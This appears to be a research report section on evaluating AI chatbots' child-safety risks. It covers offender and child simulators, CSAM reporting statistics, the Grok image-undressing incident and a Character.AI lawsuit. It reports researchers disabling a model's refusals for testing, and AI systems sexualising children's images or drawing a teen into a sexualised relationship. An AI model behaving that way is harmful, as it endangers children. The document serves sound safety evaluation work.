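A realistic simulator could help the offenders it is meant to stop. A simulated offender is the greater danger, because a program that learns to lead a teenager towards a meeting while keeping the replies positive could do the same to a real child. A simulated child is less dangerous, but an offender could practise on it or use it for sexual role-play. Building one can also involve weakening a model's safeguards. Arif and colleagues altered the model that played the child because it sometimes refused to continue sensitive scenarios.

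Researchers differ in what they release. An and colleagues withhold StagePilot's full code, model, prompts and data, and omit details needed to rebuild it from their paper. They plan to publish a selection with the sensitive parts removed and to give further access only to researchers and institutions whose identity they have checked. Mock and colleagues publish their grading criteria, prompts and methods but withhold the full scenarios and transcripts, some of which involve suicide methods or disclosures of abuse. Rath and colleagues warned that others could use their simulated children to undermine safety, but chose to release the user models, prompts and conversations.

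Offenders can already misuse ordinary language models, so keeping simulators secret offers only partial protection. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking a simulator's realism or repeating a test. For simulated children, a fair compromise seems to be publishing the grading criteria and general scenario descriptions, and checking who receives the rest. A simulated offender needs tighter control. Its makers could keep it on their own computers, run it against a developer's model or detector, and return only the scores and a general description of the failures. Independent reviewers would still need to inspect some transcripts, because the developer could not otherwise tell a weakness in its model from a fault in the simulator.

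## Evidence from real use and real cases

Only records of real use can show whether prompt sets, proxy tasks and simulations predict how a model behaves with real users. If one model fails half as often as another with simulated children, it should also fail less often with real ones. If it doesn't, the simulation didn't measure what it was meant to measure.

Evidence from real use comes late, because a failure is recorded only after somebody has suffered harm or tried to cause it. Developers can limit the damage by releasing a feature to a few users first, but those users are still exposed to its faults. Most of the records are kept for other purposes, such as police work or litigation, so evaluators need to know what was counted in each.

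### Company reports to NCMEC

The largest record is the CyberTipline, to which US service providers must report apparent CSAM. It received 21.3 million reports in 2025, and NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* links 1.5 million of them to generative AI, up from 67,000 in 2024 and 4,700 in 2023.

More than 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had scanned data for training AI models and found possible CSAM in it. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* page divides up the remaining 400,000 or so:

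| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Using AI to engage with or alter a CSAM file, with no text prompt included | More than 145,000 |
| Trying to generate CSAM by uploading a file and writing a prompt | More than 30,000 |
| CSAM in training data | More than 12,000 |
| Generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | More than 7,000 |
| Other exploitation, such as through chat | More than 3,000 |
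| Some link to AI, but too little information to tell what | More than 200,000 |

Only about one in 200 of the 1.5 million reports clearly concerned someone who had made or possessed AI-generated CSAM. The true share may be higher, because half the reports in the table are too vague to classify.

Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains that companies tick the single "Generative AI" box on the reporting form for different reasons. In the first half of 2025 NCMEC received 485,000 reports with the box ticked. Amazon sent 380,000 of them, and Bloomberg revealed in January 2026 that none of these involved AI-generated material. Amazon had also set its matching software to flag doubtful cases, so many of the files may not have been CSAM at all. In the months before Bloomberg's report, journalists and a US Senate press release had taken the total as evidence of a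 surge in AI-generated material.

Pfefferkorn concluded that there had never been a massive increase in AI-generated CSAM. NCMEC's later breakdown mostly supports her on finished images. But it also includes about 182,000 reports of offenders possessing such material, making it or trying to use AI on abuse images, which is a lot of misuse even if most of it is not what the headlines described.

Companies also overlook AI-generated material. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC staff labelled more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies that reported them had labelled about 11,000. Some reports also contain too little information to act on. More than half of those from xAI and from Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, did not include enough information to show where the offence took place, although NCMEC noticed a marked improvement from xAI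 in early 2026.

OpenAI publishes its own totals. The 2024 figures below come from the WIRED article *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*, and the latest figures come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page.

| Period | Reports to NCMEC | Pieces of content reported |
|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 947 | 3,252 |
| January–June 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 |
| January–June 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 |

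Between the first two periods, reports rose 79-fold but the amount of content reported rose only 23-fold. The average report covered three or four pieces of content in 2024 and about one in 2025, so some of the rise in reports reflects how OpenAI grouped content into reports. ChatGPT's weekly users also roughly quadrupled in the year to August 2025. Allowing for that growth, reported content per user rose about sixfold, which is still a large increase.

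Even the sixfold rise does not measure how often the model failed, because OpenAI reports both uploads of abuse images and requests for them, including attempts that its systems blocked. It also counts the same user or image more than once if it turns up in different places, and files extra reports on the most serious cases. An evaluator would want to know in how many of the 126,597 reports the model did what the user asked, but the published totals do not separate these from refusals.

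### How reports can double while misuse stays the same

The number of reports a company files depends on four things:

reports = attempts at misuse × share detected × reports per detected attempt + false alarms

Suppose users of a service attempt misuse 10,000 times in each of two years. In the second year, the company installs better detection software, lowers the software's alarm threshold, and starts filing a follow-up report in two out of five cases.

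| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts at misuse | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Share detected | 40% | 50% |
| Reports per detected attempt | 1 | 1.4 |
| False alarms | 0 | 1,000 |
| Reports filed | 4,000 | 8,000 |

Reports double although nobody has behaved worse. All three changes are plausible, since OpenAI files supplementary reports and Amazon chose a low threshold. A new law can have an even larger effect. Reports of child sex trafficking rose from 5,976 in the first half of 2024 to 62,891 in the first half of 2025, and NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a wake-up call* attributes the jump to the REPORT Act, which made such reports compulsory.

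By the same equation, the number of reports would stay the same if misuse doubled while offenders learned to evade half of the detection. A company could separate the two effects by running its old and new software on the same month's traffic. In the example, the new software would catch 25% more attempts, and the company could publish that figure next to its totals.

### What the Internet Watch Foundation finds

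The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity whose analysts assess reports from the public and also search the web for CSAM. Its figures therefore include material that no AI company detected, such as images from models that offenders run on their own computers. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF identified 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than the 4,512 it found in all of 2025.

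The problem's apparent growth rate depends on the unit of measurement. IWF published three comparisons of 2025 with 2024, in *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026), *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) and *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’*. The last row of the table can be derived from the two rows above it.

| What IWF counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
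|---|---|---|---|
| Reports containing realistic AI-generated CSAM | 193 | 491 | +154% |
| Images and videos together | About 7,040 | 8,029 | +14% |
| Videos | 13 | 3,440 | +26,362% |
| Images alone | About 7,030 | About 4,590 | −35% |

The number of still images apparently fell by a third in 2025, the year of the most alarming headline. The most likely explanation is that video models became good enough for offenders to use, though a change in where the analysts looked could have had a similar effect. Because of that fall, the 40% rise in 2026 starts from a low base. Images appeared in 2026 at about 1.8 times the 2024 rate and 2.8 times the 2025 rate.

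Report Remove, a UK service that helps under-18s get sexual images of themselves taken down, received 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* says some of these fakes may have been made with ordinary editing software rather than AI. The rise could also mean that more children have heard of the service.

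The main weakness of IWF's figures for evaluators is that a picture on a website does not show which model made it. The figures are good evidence that safeguards have failed somewhere, but evaluators cannot use them to confirm or refute a test score for a particular product.

### Grok in January 2026

The Grok episode concerns a particular product and happened largely in public. Grok answers posts on X, Musk's social network, and at the end of 2025 it would edit photographs at users' request. On 31 December Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Users then discovered that Grok would also undress or sexualise people in real photographs, including children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. In one case it turned a schoolgirl's selfie into a picture of her in a bikini, according to Briefly's *Grok AI generated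 about 3m sexualised images this month, research says*, which summarises the Guardian's reporting.

Because Grok posted its pictures publicly, outsiders could collect them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate drew a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images that Grok produced over 11 days. It judged 12,995 to be sexualised, and 101 of those appeared to show children. Scaling up gives the figure that most newspapers printed:

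101 / 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 23,300 sexualised images of children

The sample contained only 101 such images, so the true figure could be anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000 from sampling error alone (95% confidence). Mistakes in judging age would widen that range, since it is rarely possible to tell from a picture whether someone is 17 or 19.

Other counts used different definitions. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found that 2% of some 20,000 images showed people who looked 18 or younger. That is four times the Center's share, but it includes people who looked 18 and nonsexual images. The New York Times used one AI model to find women and another to find sexual content in 525,000 images, then checked a selection by hand, according to an article reproduced in a record of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026).

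"Sexualised" is also a wider category than CSAM. A picture of a child in a bikini is a serious violation of that child, but it might not meet the legal definition, so 23,300 is not a count of illegal images. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an AI incident database entry, describes all 3 million sexualised images as non-consensual, although the Center had counted sexual images whether or not they were consensual.

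In another respect the estimates are too low, because they cover only what Grok posted on X. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that IWF found people had also used Grok's separate app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13. Nobody outside the company could sample that app's output. Even on X, researchers depend on the company's cooperation for access. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research by his organisation, AlgorithmWatch, into sexual images made without consent.

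Regulators moved quickly at first. RTTNews' *UK's Ofcom launches probe into X over online safety concerns* reports that Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and demanded an explanation by 9 January. Around that deadline, X limited the feature to paying users. Indonesia and Malaysia announced that they would block Grok. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January, and X added further restrictions on 14 January.

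Progress since then has been slow. In February and March, Ofcom's researchers were to test X and Grok through accounts Ofcom managed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*. By then X had changed the product, so a good result could not have shown how Grok behaved in early January. On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and complaint handling. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) still listed the case as open. British law also gives Ofcom less power over a standalone chatbot than over a social network, as Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* notes.

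Little is public about how xAI tested the editing feature before releasing it. Ofcom's eventual decision may reveal more, because its original questions included whether X had properly assessed the risks to children. US law would have stopped xAI from asking Grok for CSAM. That is a real obstacle to testing, but it is a poor excuse in this case, because the law would not have stopped a tester from uploading photographs of consenting adults and asking Grok to undress them. When about 65% of a product's public images are sexualised, a few dozen such requests would almost certainly have exposed the weakness.

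Grok's poor results on CAREBench fit with what happened on X, but the benchmark appeared five months later and covers text, so the results cannot count as a successful prediction.

### Records of conversations with children

Reports and image counts contain little about how chatbots treat children who talk to them. Researchers need to see the conversations, which are nearly always private.

A company can analyse its chatbot's logs without having staff read them. Anthropic described a system that does this, Clio, in 2024. A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, another model describes each group, and the system discards groups with too few people. Staff see only each remaining group's description and size.

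This works well for finding common uses that nobody thought to test, but badly for finding rare dangers, because the rule that protects privacy by removing small groups may also remove the few conversations in which an adult sought help to abuse a child. A company can search for those with a classifier instead. At OpenAI, human experts review a conversation only when a classifier flags it, which limits the intrusion but means the company can't tell what the classifier missed. Reading a random sample of the unflagged conversations would hardly help if sexual replies to children are as rare as Meta's figure of 0.02% suggests.

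Logs also may not show that a user who registered as an adult is a child. No company holds logs for models that people run on their own computers, as Anderegg allegedly did.

Lawsuits can reveal months of one child's conversations with a chatbot, far more than any test covers. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the makers of Character.AI in a Florida federal court in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that the company's chatbots had drawn him into an emotionally dependent and sexualised relationship. In May 2025 the judge allowed most of her claims to proceed, and in January 2026 the parties agreed to settle.

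Because the case settled, no jury decided whether the chatbot caused the death. The case still helps testers because it points to a danger that builds up over months, which a five-turn simulation would miss. But families sue over the worst outcomes, and their lawyers choose the most damaging passages. Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* (2026) mentions similar suits against OpenAI and Meta. No number of such suits could establish how common the harm is, since children who come to no harm don't appear in court. Cases that reach judgment, as New Mexico's did against Meta, add internal company documents, which may show how often the harm occurs.

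Surveys can reach children whose experiences nobody reported, whatever app they used. Common Sense Media surveyed 1,060 American teenagers in 2025 and found that 72% had tried an AI companion. About a third of those users, or roughly a quarter of all the teenagers surveyed, had felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did.

But "uncomfortable" could mean anything from a clumsy joke to sexual coercion, and a question this vague inflates the count of minor harm. Teenagers may also forget an incident or be too embarrassed to mention it, and someone who has been groomed may not yet regard it as abuse. These problems mostly lead surveys to undercount serious harm. Asking about specific events in the past month would reduce both the inflation and the undercounting. Surveys of teenagers also leave out younger children, who may be less able to recognise manipulation.

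Some researchers ask young people to donate their actual conversations. This avoids errors of memory and, unlike the use of decoys, doesn't require an adult to imitate a child. But collection is slow and samples are small. The real conversations in *YouthSafe*, for example, are detailed but reflect the habits of only fifteen people. Donors also choose what to share, and teenagers are likely to withhold the conversations that matter most.

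### Turning cases into tests

Real cases are most useful to evaluators as a source of new tests. OpenAI already shares some patterns of misuse in general terms so that other companies can prepare for them. Testers can do the same with cases involving children, without reusing a victim's words:

1. A small authorised team reads the records and extracts the pattern. For example, a child hints at trouble at home, the chatbot promises to keep it secret, and over the following weeks the child stops mentioning friends. The team notes where the chatbot should have acted and leaves out names, places, quotations and unusual details.
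2. Other writers, who have not seen the records, create new scenarios from the pattern, with a different child, setting and wording each time. They cannot copy phrases they have never read.
3. Child protection practitioners check whether each scenario could plausibly happen and whether the rewriting has removed what made the original dangerous.

The developer should then run the scenarios on the version of the model that failed in the real case. If that version passes them all, the scenarios have left out something important about the case. It would also help to build the test from some cases and set the rest aside. If models that do badly on the test also failed in the cases set aside, that is some evidence that the test predicts real behaviour. Almost no existing tests can offer such evidence.

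Tests built this way leave out the kinds of cases that are missing from the records. If most of the patterns come from lawsuits, the tests will concentrate on long, tragic relationships with companion chatbots and include too few of the brief sexual approaches that children ignore and never report. Drawing patterns from several kinds of records reduces this bias.

### Privacy and consent

The first objection is that victims never agreed to become test material. Removing names does not fully resolve this, because an unusual sequence of events can identify someone to people who know them, and survivors may recognise their own stories. Testers can reduce the risk by using only patterns that appear in several unrelated cases, and by asking survivors or their families for permission where this would not cause further distress. Anyone may lawfully read a conversation published in a court file,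 but a family that sued to hold a company to account has not agreed to let that company's competitors train on the transcript.

Log analysis raises a broader worry about surveillance. Even if no employee reads a conversation, software has processed all of it, and a child who suspects this may stop confiding in the AI when they have no one else to tell. Defenders reply that companies already process every message in order to answer it, and that automatic summaries reveal less than human review. These are good reasons to allow counting broad types of conversation, but weaker reasons to keep children's most intimate messages for research. A company that wants to keep those messages should ask permission separately and delete the originals once it has extracted the pattern.

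People who donate their messages consent to sharing them, but the friend, relative or offender they were talking to has not, so researchers should remove other people's details before analysis. Chats with a bot mostly avoid this problem, although the child may mention other people. Donated files can also contain sexual images that teenagers took of themselves, which would put the researchers in possession of CSAM. Collecting only text avoids most of that risk but loses some context.

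Parental consent, which ethics committees usually require for research with minors, is harder to handle. It protects children from agreeing to something they don't understand, but it also excludes children whose parent is the abuser and many who would never let a parent see what they told a chatbot. A committee could allow older teenagers to take part with an independent adviser in place of a parent, if the researchers explain beforehand when they would have to break confidentiality to protect a child in danger.
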